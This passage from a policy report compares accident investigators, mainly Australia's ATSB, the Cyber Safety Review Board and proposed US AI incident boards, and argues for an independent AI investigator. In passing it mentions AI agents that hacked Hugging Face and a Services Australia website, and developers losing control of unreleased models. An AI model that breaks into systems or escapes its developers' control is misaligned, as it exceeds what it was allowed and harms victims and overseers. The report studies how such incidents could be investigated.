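The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) has had no such crisis. In 2014 budget shortfalls forced it to cut 12% of its staff, and it warned that it could not do as many investigations as people asked for, according to AIN's *Australian Safety Bureau Faces Budget Cuts* (2014). Later, under chief commissioner Greg Hood, it scaled back investigations of non-fatal air accidents because of limited resources, according to SBS's *Air safety body to cut back investigations*. Figures given to the Australian Parliament show the change.

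| Year | Aircraft accident investigations | Average days taken |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 83 | 197 |
| 2016 | 50 | 283 |
| 2018 | 16 | 429 |
| 2021 | 17 | 741 |
| 2025 | 33 | 428 |

The bureau took on far fewer cases and the average case took longer, probably in part because it had dropped the short, simple ones. Someone who saw only the right-hand column might conclude that the staff had become slow. The left-hand column can also mislead, because it omits the roughly 100 short factual briefs on accidents that the bureau produced in 2025.

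The bureau has never had the money to investigate some other accidents. When the national maritime regulator took over domestic commercial vessels in 2018, the bureau got no funding to investigate their accidents, so it still covers only interstate and overseas shipping, according to ATSB (2025). In rail, it can start only a few cases a year and relies on contributions from the states, some of which pay nothing. Whether the bureau investigates a rail accident can therefore depend on which state it happens in.

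#### The money

The bureau expected to overspend by A$2.0 million in 2025–26 to carry out its legal duties, according to ATSB's *Entity resources and planned performance* (2026). The May 2026 budget gave it about A$4.1 million a year in new money for four years, but its appropriation rose only from A$25.9 million to A$26.4 million, apparently because most of the new money replaced temporary funding that was running out. The appropriation is due to reach A$27.6 million by 2029–30. If prices rise by 2.5% a year, that will be worth almost 4% less than the 2025–26 appropriation.

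The government did ask for advice on a permanent solution. It appointed John Skerritt, a former head of Australia's medicines regulator, to examine the finances of the bureau and two transport safety regulators. His terms of reference, in the Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Australian Transport Safety and Investigation Bodies Financial Sustainability Review*, included options for charging industry. He delivered his report in February 2024, but the department's account doesn't include his recommendations.

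In December 2025 Senator Matthew Canavan asked why the government still hadn't responded to the review. The minister at the hearing pointed out that the bureau had received extra money, and the written answer was that the government was still considering the review (the Australian Parliament's *Question on notice no. 284*). In August 2026 the bureau's corporate plan, ATSB (2026), still listed working with the department to find options for the bureau's long-term finances. That department also makes the transport policy that the bureau may have to criticise.

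#### How the bureau measures itself

Australia publishes more of these figures than most countries, and they show how easily a measure can make an investigator look better or worse than it is. *Marine incidents prominent in ATSB year-in-review* (Sexton, 2026) reports that the bureau counted 304 "safety products" in 2025, almost twice as many as in 2023, but only 91 were final investigation reports. The rest included 26 videos. The bureau opened 64 accident and incident investigations in 2024–25, about 0.4% of the more than 15,000 notifications it receives a year. That share looks terrible, but many of the notifications are about birds hitting aircraft.

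The acceptance figures changed with time and with the counting method. In a 2023 question to the Australian Parliament, a senator put the share of 2021–22 safety problems that had been addressed at 74%. The bureau now gives 90% for the same year. The figure rose partly because some companies had acted in the meantime, and partly because the bureau had started to count a partly solved problem as half a solved one. Comparisons between years are fair only if the recommendations are equally old and the counting rule is the same.

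In 2024–25 the bureau missed all three of its time targets. Its medium-sized investigations, for example, took a median of 20.5 months against a target of 12. The following year it replaced the targets. It now aims to complete 65% of investigations within 18 months and to publish some kind of report on 80% of them within 12. The second target is partly sensible, because an interim report can warn people early. But an investigator shouldn't be able to replace a measure it keeps missing. The statute should define the measures, and the national audit office should calculate them.

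### Do independence and money make anyone safer?

Acceptance rates are the most quoted evidence. The NTSB has long reported that recipients adopt about 80% of its recommendations, and in Australia 86% of the safety problems identified in 2023–24 had been addressed a year later. These rates show that recipients often act, but not that they acted because the investigator was independent or that their actions prevented anything.

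No published study seems to have compared how many accidents followed similar accidents with and without an independent investigation. Such a study would be very hard to do because investigators choose the worst cases, an industry often improves after its worst year anyway, and serious accidents are rare. Suppose a country has four major AI incidents a year and an investigator's work reduces that to three. A researcher would need about 55 years of data from before the investigator existed and another 55 from after to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level.

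*Learning from Complexity* (2002), by Pamela Haunschild and Bilian Ni Sullivan, found that US airlines whose earlier accidents and incidents had more varied causes went on to have fewer accidents, mainly among specialist carriers. The researchers thought that varied causes made airlines search more deeply instead of blaming the pilot. This fits the case for thorough investigations, but the study didn't test whether it matters who carries them out.

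Matthew Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) has a stronger design because it compares cases just above and just below the penalty size at which OSHA issued press releases. A press release led to 73% fewer violations at similar workplaces within five kilometres. Publicity about one company's failings can evidently change how others behave. However, the press releases announced fines, so the effect may have come from fear of blame, which a no-blame investigator tries not to create.

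There is less evidence about the effects of funding. The median time for the ATSB's largest investigations fell from 38.3 months in 2021–22 to 21.6 months in 2024–25, a period when temporary funding paid for about 15 extra staff. But each of those medians covers only eight reports, and the median for medium-sized investigations rose slightly.

#### What research on regulators adds

Political scientists have studied regulators far more than accident investigators. Martino Maggetti compared 16 Western European regulators in *De Facto Independence after Delegation* (2007) and found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. But in *Shall the Law Set Them Free?* (2013), Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop found that regulators with stronger legal protection tended to be more independent in practice.

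In *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies* (2016), Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik found a possible reason for the disagreement. He studied about 700 top appointments to more than 100 agencies in 16 countries. People with ties to a governing party were more likely to be appointed when the agency had greater legal independence. A government evidently has more reason to put an ally in charge of an agency if it can't give that agency orders. The rules for appointing an AI investigator are therefore at least as important as the rules for dismissing one.

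Central banks offer the best precedent for measuring independence in practice rather than in law. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti (1992) studied up to 72 countries and found that legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones. In developing countries, how often the bank's governor was replaced was a better measure of independence. A legislature could easily add the turnover of the investigator's chiefs and board members to the annual figures.

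None of this proves that an independent AI investigator would prevent incidents. The argument for independence rests mostly on cases like those in Korea and Greece, where people couldn't believe the findings because the investigator was too close to the government or because there was no investigator. Those cases are a good reason to want an independent investigator, but supporters of a bill shouldn't promise that it would prevent a specific number of incidents.

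### Who checks the investigator?

People may reasonably worry that an investigator answers to nobody if neither ministers nor companies can control it. Investigators can be slow or badly run, as the CSB was in the early 2010s, and a wrong report can ruin a company or a pilot who has no right of appeal.

Outsiders can check much about an investigator without being able to edit its reports, and money and speed are the easiest things to check. In 2019 the Australian Auditor-General examined how efficiently the ATSB investigated, comparing it with its own past and with similar bodies abroad. According to SBS's *Transport investigations not timely*, the audit found that the ATSB had missed its time targets for eight years and that complex reports took about 19 months, and it recommended dealing with the delays. The EPA's inspector general has done similar work on the CSB, and neither office had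 to decide whether the investigators were right about an accident.

Legislative hearings can go further, because members can ask about the reasoning in public. In 2019 an Australian Senate committee examined the bureau's report on a fatal 2017 crash during a flight for Angel Flight, a charity whose volunteer pilots carry patients (the Australian Parliament's *Performance of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau* (2019)). The bureau had compared the safety of the charity's flights with that of other private flights. One senator pointed out that one of the comparisons showed only a 17.8% probability that the charity's flights were more accident-prone, as Australian Flying reported. Another asked how many of the charity's pilots the bureau had questioned about pressure to fly. These were good questions that an investigator should have to answer, but they would have been pressure if a minister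 had asked them in private before publication.

Ministers can have a limited role too. Australia's transport minister publishes a statement of expectations for the bureau, which replies publicly and reports to the minister every quarter. The current statement runs to June 2027 and covers topics such as priorities, training and finances. Publication is the main safeguard, because anyone could see if the minister told the bureau not to investigate airports.

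#### Correcting mistakes

An investigator should reopen a case when important new evidence appears. In February 1989 a cargo door tore off a United Airlines jet near Hawaii, killing nine people. The NTSB first concluded that the door had not been properly latched. The US Navy then recovered the door from the Pacific, and in 1992 the NTSB issued a new report that blamed an electrical fault. The parents of one of the passengers who died had spent years arguing for that explanation.

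Australia's bureau used to have a target of zero changes to its published findings. It met the target in 2024–25, but the target isn't among its measures for 2025–26. The target presumably encouraged care before publication, but the NTSB's correction would have counted as a failure under it. A bill for an AI investigator should let companies, victims and outside researchers petition to reopen a case, and require a published answer within a fixed period. Reopening will probably be more common for AI than for aircraft, because a better method of examining a model may appear a year after the report.

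#### Review by other investigators

Auditors can judge whether a report was late, but it usually takes other investigators to tell whether its investigators missed something obvious. The EU's Rail Safety Directive requires national investigating bodies to run a programme of peer reviews to monitor one another's effectiveness and independence. The programme is weakened because countries are only encouraged to take part and each body decides whether to publish its own review. It also couldn't have helped in Greece before the crash, because the country had no working body to review.

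Peer reviewers may be biased because the investigator they review could later review them. An AI investigator will also have no exact peers at first, so a mixed panel could review it every three years. Accident investigators from aviation or rail would judge its methods, and AI researchers with no ties to a developer would judge its experiments. The panel should pick a few closed cases at random, read each file in full, including the evidence the investigators rejected, and publish its opinion. The investigator could disagree publicly, and should change a report only if there is new evidence or it reconsiders its own findings.

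## Judging the AI investigation bodies proposed so far

By December 2026, members of Congress had proposed at least three new boards to deal with AI risks or incidents. All three bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them and can improve them first. They can also learn from the Cyber Safety Review Board, which examined major hacks from 2022 until the government dismissed its members in January 2025.

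The table compares that board with a 2023 plan to make it permanent and with two of the new bills. "Not stated" means the text contains no such provision. The last column is based on Johnson's article about Senator Ed Markey's bill, and "not covered" means the article doesn't discuss that point.

| Test | Cyber Safety Review Board | 2023 plan to make it permanent | Warner's AI Risk Board | Markey's investigation board |
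|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placement | Department of Homeland Security | Department of Homeland Security | National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Commerce Department | Federal board that coordinates with the commerce secretary |
| Leaders | Part-time members chosen by the homeland security secretary | Up to 20 members chosen by the secretary | Members chosen by five agency heads, plus outsiders chosen by the commerce secretary | Five members, chosen by the president with the Senate's consent, for five years |
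| Removal | At the secretary's will | Not stated | For breaking conflict rules or failing to get a security clearance | Not covered |
| Source of money | The department's cybersecurity agency | Not stated | Not stated | Not covered |
| Surge reserve | None | Not stated | Not stated | Not covered |
| Evidence powers | None | Subpoenas, but not against government bodies | None | Subpoenas for witnesses |
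| Publication | Through the secretary | The secretary releases all or part of each report | No incident reports | Not covered |
| Conflicts of interest | Members stand aside case by case | Outside members stand aside if their employer has a financial interest | Members disclose interests and stand aside, but may work for developers | Not covered |

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

In May 2021 President Biden ordered the Department of Homeland Security to set up a board to review major cyber incidents. Russian hackers had recently got into several federal departments through network software made by SolarWinds, and officials wanted something like the NTSB for hacking. About half the members came from government agencies such as the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA), and the rest came from outside government, including executives of Google and Verizon. All the members had other jobs.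 The department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, provided staff and money. The board could ask companies for evidence but could not compel them to provide it.

The board had completed two reviews by January 2024, when the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs held a hearing on the board's record and future (*The Cyber Safety Review Board*, 2024). One review covered a flaw in Log4j, free software used in a huge number of programs. The other covered Lapsus$, a loose group of mostly young hackers.

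The third review, published in April 2024, was much blunter. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to forge logins and read email at 22 organisations, including the commerce secretary's. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It also criticised Microsoft for leaving an inaccurate explanation of the theft on its website for months and correcting it only after the board asked about it repeatedly. In June 2024 Microsoft's president told a House committee that the company accepted responsibility for every problem in the report.

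In less than eight months, a part-time board with no subpoena power produced a report that embarrassed one of the world's largest companies. This is good evidence that an investigator can be useful without strong powers, but the conditions were unusually good. The State Department had discovered the intrusion in its own logs, so Microsoft wasn't the only source of evidence. Microsoft also had a strong reason to cooperate because it sells a lot of software to the federal government. In an incident like the Hugging Face hack, by contrast, the developer holds most of the evidence about why its agents acted as they did.

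The board's choice of cases was less impressive. Biden ordered the board to start with the SolarWinds intrusions, but it took up Log4j instead and never reviewed SolarWinds. Officials thought others had already studied SolarWinds enough. They may have been right, but the hackers had broken into the Homeland Security and Justice departments, which both had seats on the board. An investigator that avoids its members' worst failures will look compromised even if it has a decent reason.

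Industry members caused a similar problem. Heather Adkins of Google, the deputy chair, gave up that role for the Microsoft review, and Dmitri Alperovitch, who co-founded the security company CrowdStrike, replaced her. Both companies compete with Microsoft. Alperovitch had left CrowdStrike years earlier, and nothing suggests he treated Microsoft unfairly, but a company that dislikes a report will look for connections like this.

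#### The dismissals

On 20 January 2025, the new administration's first day, the acting homeland security secretary dismissed all members of the department's advisory committees, saying he wanted to stop the misuse of resources. The dismissals stopped the Cyber Safety Review Board's review of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign that had reached at least nine American telecoms companies.

The memo applied to every advisory committee in the department, so it doesn't show that anyone wanted to stop this particular review. But it does show that a board that exists only by executive order is easy to close. The White House could remove every member of the Cyber Safety Review Board without anyone's agreement, while closing the CSB would require Congress.

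The Salt Typhoon review would have tested the board's independence from government too. The hackers had reached systems that phone companies use to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. The FBI relies on those wiretaps and had a seat on the board. A full-time board with no serving officials would have been better placed to ask whether the government's own requirements had made the networks easier to attack.

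### The 2023 plan to make the board permanent

The Department of Homeland Security had already proposed putting the board into law. The proposed text, CISA's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board*, would have required the secretary to maintain the board, so a president could not have abolished it without Congress. But it sets no grounds for dismissing members and no deadline for replacing them, so the secretary could still have dismissed every member in the middle of a case and left the seats vacant.

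Some of the plan is worth copying. The board could open a case on its own initiative if two-thirds of its members agreed. With 20 members divided equally between government and outsiders, a case would need 14 votes, so the outsiders would have to persuade at least four officials. That is a high bar, but the secretary couldn't veto the case. The plan would also bar the use of the board's reports in lawsuits for damages, as American law already does for NTSB reports.

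The plan's rules on evidence give companies a reason to cooperate early. If a company hands over documents voluntarily or at the board's first request, regulators can't take action against it using information they got only through that submission. The company loses this protection if the board has to issue a subpoena. The protection from lawsuits covers only the submission and papers written solely to prepare it, so courts can still obtain ordinary business records. An AI bill could use the same distinction so that a developer couldn't keep its logs from victims by giving those logs to the investigator.

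The plan assumes that the company handing over evidence was the victim of a hack. It lets prosecutors use voluntarily supplied evidence to pursue offences arising from the incident. A hacked bank has little to fear from that, but a developer whose own agent did the hacking might fear prosecution, and so might its engineers. Witnesses in an AI investigation would need a firmer promise that what they tell the investigator will not be used against them.

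The board's subpoena power would also be hard to use and limited in scope. Only the government members would vote on a subpoena, and two-thirds of those voting would have to agree. They would first have to consider whether it might affect diplomacy, intelligence work or a criminal case. If a company refused to comply, the chair would have to ask the attorney general to sue. The board could have compelled Microsoft to explain the 2023 intrusion, for example, but it couldn't subpoena any government body, or officials about their duties, even if a federal department had played a part in an intrusion.

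The secretary would receive the finished report and share all or part of it with the public. The text requires the secretary to ensure that reviews are independent, but gives the secretary control over the members, the staff and publication. It also provides no money. The secretary would assign permanent staff and could borrow others from elsewhere in government, and outside members would work unpaid.

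The board's critics generally wanted more separation than this. Their suggestions included full-time members without industry jobs, staff who report to the board, and published criteria for choosing cases. Those changes would cost more, and some executives willing to serve part-time would refuse to leave their companies. That loss seems acceptable for AI, because an investigator can still consult executives as witnesses or technical advisers.

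Another House bill would make the department a worse place for an AI investigator than it was for a cyber one. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, as Rep. Ted Lieu's office describes it, the department could order companies to take emergency action against dangerous AI systems after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. If the department ordered a shutdown too late, a board inside it would have to investigate the secretary who appointed the board's members.

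### Senator Markey's investigation board

Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations in September 2026. It looks much more like an accident investigator than the Cyber Safety Review Board did. According to Johnson, its five members would serve five-year terms, and no more than three could come from one party. The board would not assign legal fault or liability, and it would work separately from regulators' reviews and enforcement. Its technical staff would include engineers, malware analysts and digital forensics experts.

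The membership rules are similar to the NTSB's and have the same weaknesses. A president could leave the other party's seats empty and could probably dismiss members at will. Letting members serve until their successors take office and giving career staff their own powers would help.

The board would also look for gaps in federal oversight. It is useful to write this power into the law because an agency that had failed to act could otherwise claim that its conduct was outside the board's remit. But the board would have to coordinate with the commerce secretary, whose department tests frontier models and promotes exports of American AI. Exchanging information would do little harm, but if "coordinate" came to mean agreeing which cases to take or what to publish, the board would need permission from an official it might have to criticise. The bill should state that the secretary has no say over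 cases, evidence or reports.

#### Which incidents the board could investigate

The bill covers hacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure, so it would leave out some of the incidents that prompted the proposal. It wouldn't cover the break-in at Services Australia's website, because the agent attacked a foreign government. It might not cover the Hugging Face incident either, because Hugging Face is a private company. The board could argue that Hugging Face qualifies, since the US government counts information technology as critical infrastructure. But a developer could challenge the board's authority in court, as Transocean did when the CSB investigated its drilling rig.

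The bill does cover weaknesses in the AI supply chain and near misses, which it describes as hacks that someone "narrowly averted". But an AI system can cause grave harm without hacking anything. If a model gave a terrorist working instructions for a biological weapon, or a hospital's AI system prescribed the wrong doses to hundreds of patients, the board might have no authority to investigate. Congress may prefer to start with hacks because they have happened and legislators understand them. If so, the law should at least cover any hack by a model that an American company develops or runs, whoever the victim is.

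#### What the board would need for money

A law that creates an agency often authorises funding for it, but Congress normally has to appropriate the money separately, which is why the CSB opened years after its law passed. Markey's bill could avoid the same delay by appropriating money for the first few years, including a reserve big enough for at least one large case.

Markey's board would probably cost more than one that only investigated hacks. A run of hacks like the one in 2026 would already strain the $38 million budget suggested earlier, and the board would also have to study supply-chain weaknesses and gaps in regulation. Unless Congress funds those studies separately, staff will tend to drop them when a big incident happens, because they are easier to postpone.

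### The bipartisan bill of November

In *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 18 November that lawmakers from both parties had proposed the board while a series of technology outages was in the news. Lawmakers were also proposing safeguards for the federal government's AI agents and closer coordination between CISA and technology providers.

Support from both parties is valuable, given how often the CSB has needed it. But a review board that also covers outages could easily spend its first years on failed software updates, because outages are frequent and affect many voters, while an AI agent's break-in may go unnoticed. A combined board should therefore have a separate AI team with its own minimum budget. Sponsors should also avoid repeating the design of the old Cyber Safety Review Board, in which one secretary chose the members and released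 the reports.

### Senator Warner's AI Risk Board

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board in the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026). He introduced the bill on 21 July with no co-sponsors, according to AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026). The board would determine which capabilities make a model a serious risk and write best practices for developers, but it would not conduct investigations.

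The membership rules suit a committee that writes technical guidance. People who work for developers could join, but they would have to disclose their financial and employment ties and could not take part in decisions from which they or their employer would directly and materially benefit. This recusal rule would be too weak for an investigator, because it doesn't clearly stop a member from voting on a report that would harm their employer, or one that would help the employer indirectly by damaging a competitor.

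The same bill would create a public database of AI incidents at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Companies, public bodies, campaign groups and researchers could report to it voluntarily. Like an accident investigator, NIST's director would have to identify causal factors in each case, including the AI system itself, how someone deployed it and how people used or misused it. But NIST would have no new power to demand the logs, so it would have to rely on public reports and whatever people chose to send.

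NIST would also have to consult the developer before publishing information about a safety incident. Accident investigators similarly send out drafts for comment, but the bill sets no deadline for the consultation, so a developer could stall. Entries must anonymise "those affected" unless they consent. The law should state that this phrase excludes the company whose model caused the incident, because a developer might argue otherwise.

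An investigator could still use the bill's definition of an AI safety incident, which is an event that materially increases the risk of endangering life, health, property or the environment. This would cover near misses and many other cases that Markey's bill leaves out. The definition is too broad for deciding which cases to take, but it would stop a developer from claiming that an incident lies outside the investigator's authority.

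The bill would also make developers give an AI security centre at the NSA access to each frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. A developer that didn't comply within a week of being notified would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day. If the NSA kept the weights, an investigator could later use them to check whether the developer had supplied the right version. Stored weights wouldn't have helped much with the Hugging Face hack, which mostly involved an unreleased model. The investigator would also have to ask an intelligence agency for the weights, so it would need a legal right to them.

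### Britain's inspectors for driverless cars

Britain has already legislated for no-blame investigations of one kind of AI system. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for the transport secretary to appoint inspectors to investigate incidents involving self-driving vehicles. Their purpose is to identify and reduce risks, not to decide who was to blame. They will have legal powers to gather evidence, so they won't depend on manufacturers to volunteer it.

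The act is a good model for a country that wants to start small. Parliament created the inspectors alongside the system for authorising the vehicles, before self-driving cars were common on British roads. Few countries in this report acted so early. Britain's railways ran for well over a century before they got a separate accident investigator.

But the transport secretary also decides which vehicles are safe enough to drive themselves. If the department authorised a car that couldn't recognise a cyclist in the rain, the inspectors would have to criticise the minister who appointed them. Britain's MAIB and RAIB have managed this kind of conflict fairly well. The new inspectors have no such record, so it would help if the department gave them a protected chief and a published budget.

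The inspectors' narrow remit is an advantage with cars, because a crash is easy to recognise. It is harder to extend to general-purpose models, because the same model might write software for a bank, answer patients' questions and help to run a warehouse. If every sector had its own inspectors, several teams could investigate the same flaw without realising it.

### The Dutch Safety Board's software cases

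The Dutch Safety Board avoids that problem because it can investigate almost any sector. It was also investigating digital failures long before the Citrix case of 2021. In 2011 a hacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued the certificates browsers use to check that a website is genuine. Someone then used fake certificates to spy on the email of roughly 300,000 people, mostly in Iran. The Dutch government used DigiNotar's certificates on its websites. The board concluded in its 2012 report that leaders of public bodies were paying too little attention to digital security.

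In the Citrix case, attackers exploited a flaw in software that many organisations used to let staff work from home. The board found that the Dutch national cybersecurity centre could not warn everyone at risk, because its legal mandate covered only the government and certain vital services. A regulator checking whether the centre had followed the law might have found nothing wrong.

These cases are the best evidence that an existing investigator can investigate AI incidents. The Dutch board has its own statute, legal powers and staff, and it has criticised the government over software as well as Covid-19. But DigiNotar was a Dutch company, and many of the victims in the Citrix case were Dutch. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, and the board has no power to enter data centres or compel testimony in those countries.

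Smaller countries therefore need a way to get evidence from the country where the developer is based. In aviation, the country that designed or built an aircraft can already take part in an investigation abroad and provide technical help. An American AI investigator could do the same when an American model causes an incident elsewhere. Australia had no American body to ask about the Medicare breach, so it had to wait for OpenAI's own briefing.

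### Proposals from researchers and campaigners

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board in 2016, partly modelled on the NTSB. He wanted independent experts to review plans for important systems, monitor those systems in use and analyse major failures. This would catch more problems than only investigating accidents. But if one body did all three jobs, it would sometimes have to investigate its own decision to approve a system that later failed.

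Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, focused on reporting. In 2024 they proposed combining mandatory reports, voluntary reports and reports from the public. An investigator could use this combination to check developers' reports against everyone else's, but it would still need its own staff and powers to find out why the incidents happened.

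Many campaigners want Congress to regulate the developers first. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations said that AI companies had not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models, and asked for binding federal safety standards and mandatory independent audits (ARI, 2026). Those measures could prevent some incidents, and an investigator can't replace them. But auditors mostly find the problems they know to look for. When an audited model still causes an incident, someone independent has to examine the audit too.

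### The argument that existing law is enough

Representative Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, put the opposing view at a House subcommittee session on the AI hacks on 2 December 2026. He pointed out that fraud, theft and unauthorised access to computers are already illegal, and wanted to know where those laws fall short before Congress adds new ones, according to White in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*. His question is sensible, since new agencies are expensive and politicians often create them because it is easier than making the old ones work.

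Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), wanted the agency to use its existing authority over companies' data security. He suggested that if current law gave developers too little reason to avoid catastrophes, the FTC could establish a clear duty to take reasonable steps against grave risks. He also told the subcommittee that companies can be held legally responsible for carelessly setting up and supervising AI systems, as Johnson reported.

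These proposals would help punish careless developers and compensate their victims. They would help less with finding out what went wrong and publishing it so that other developers can avoid the same failure. An FTC case often ends in a settlement, and the company has little reason to reveal more than it must. A lawsuit can uncover thousands of internal documents, but the two sides can settle and keep most of them private.

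The FTC can also demand information from companies for a study, even when it isn't enforcing a law, and publish a report. Chilson's side could rely more on this power, which the FTC used in September 2025 to question seven companies about AI companion chatbots. But such studies can take years. The FTC demanded information from nine social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its findings in September 2024. It can also sue the companies it studies, which gives their engineers reason to be careful about what they say. And since *Slaughter*, the president can dismiss its commissioners at will.

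#### A case where all the existing bodies did their jobs

In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver behind the wheel was looking at her phone. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

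The NTSB investigated the same crash and published its conclusions in 2019. It too found that the driver's inattention was the main cause, but it also explained what the software had done. The car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before hitting her. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it discarded its earlier data on her path. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The board also criticised Uber's safety management and Arizona's weak supervision of the tests.

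A company building a driverless car could learn far more from the NTSB's report than from the driver's conviction. The same would probably be true of AI agents. If prosecutors decided that nobody at OpenAI had intended the Hugging Face hack, they might well be right, but their decision wouldn't help other developers contain their own agents.

Stricter criminal law wouldn't solve this. Johnson reported that Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had suggested amending the main anti-hacking statute to make developers criminally liable for hacks by their agents. That would give developers a strong reason to be careful, but it would also give their engineers a strong reason to say nothing after an incident. If Congress passes such a law, it should also protect statements made to an investigator.

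#### Could Congress investigate instead?

House Democrats promised at the hearing to begin their own investigations of AI companies in January. Congressional committees can issue subpoenas and publish what they find, and they have done good investigations before. After hackers stole data on about 147 million people from the credit bureau Equifax in 2017, House Oversight Committee staff produced a detailed report on the old systems and missed software update that had let the hackers in.

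But a committee chooses its cases for political reasons as well as technical ones, and its priorities can change with every election. It also has few people who can read a model's training records. A committee can make a company's chief executive explain an incident on television, but a junior engineer might be a more useful witness and less willing to speak in public.

Burlison also doubted that a regulation that takes two or three years to develop could work for a technology that would look entirely different by then. This is a good argument against detailed technical rules, but an investigator doesn't have to write any, and its urgent recommendations could reach developers within weeks. Its reports would also help answer his question about which laws are inadequate, as the CSB's study of reactive chemicals did.

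The complaint that Congress isn't using the laws it has is also partly right. In 2022 it passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report major cyber incidents to CISA, but by the time of the hearing the government still hadn't issued the rule to implement it. Nicholas Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, warned that this leaves gaps in what the government learns about attacks on private companies. The delay is a reason to finish the rule, and another reason to put an AI investigator's reporting duty in its statute.

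Someone who agrees that the causes of AI incidents should be published but dislikes new agencies could reasonably ask Congress to expand the NTSB instead. The board already has the basic legal powers, and the Uber case shows that it can explain a software failure. To investigate AI outside transport, it would need a change in its law, a separate budget and several specialists it doesn't yet employ.
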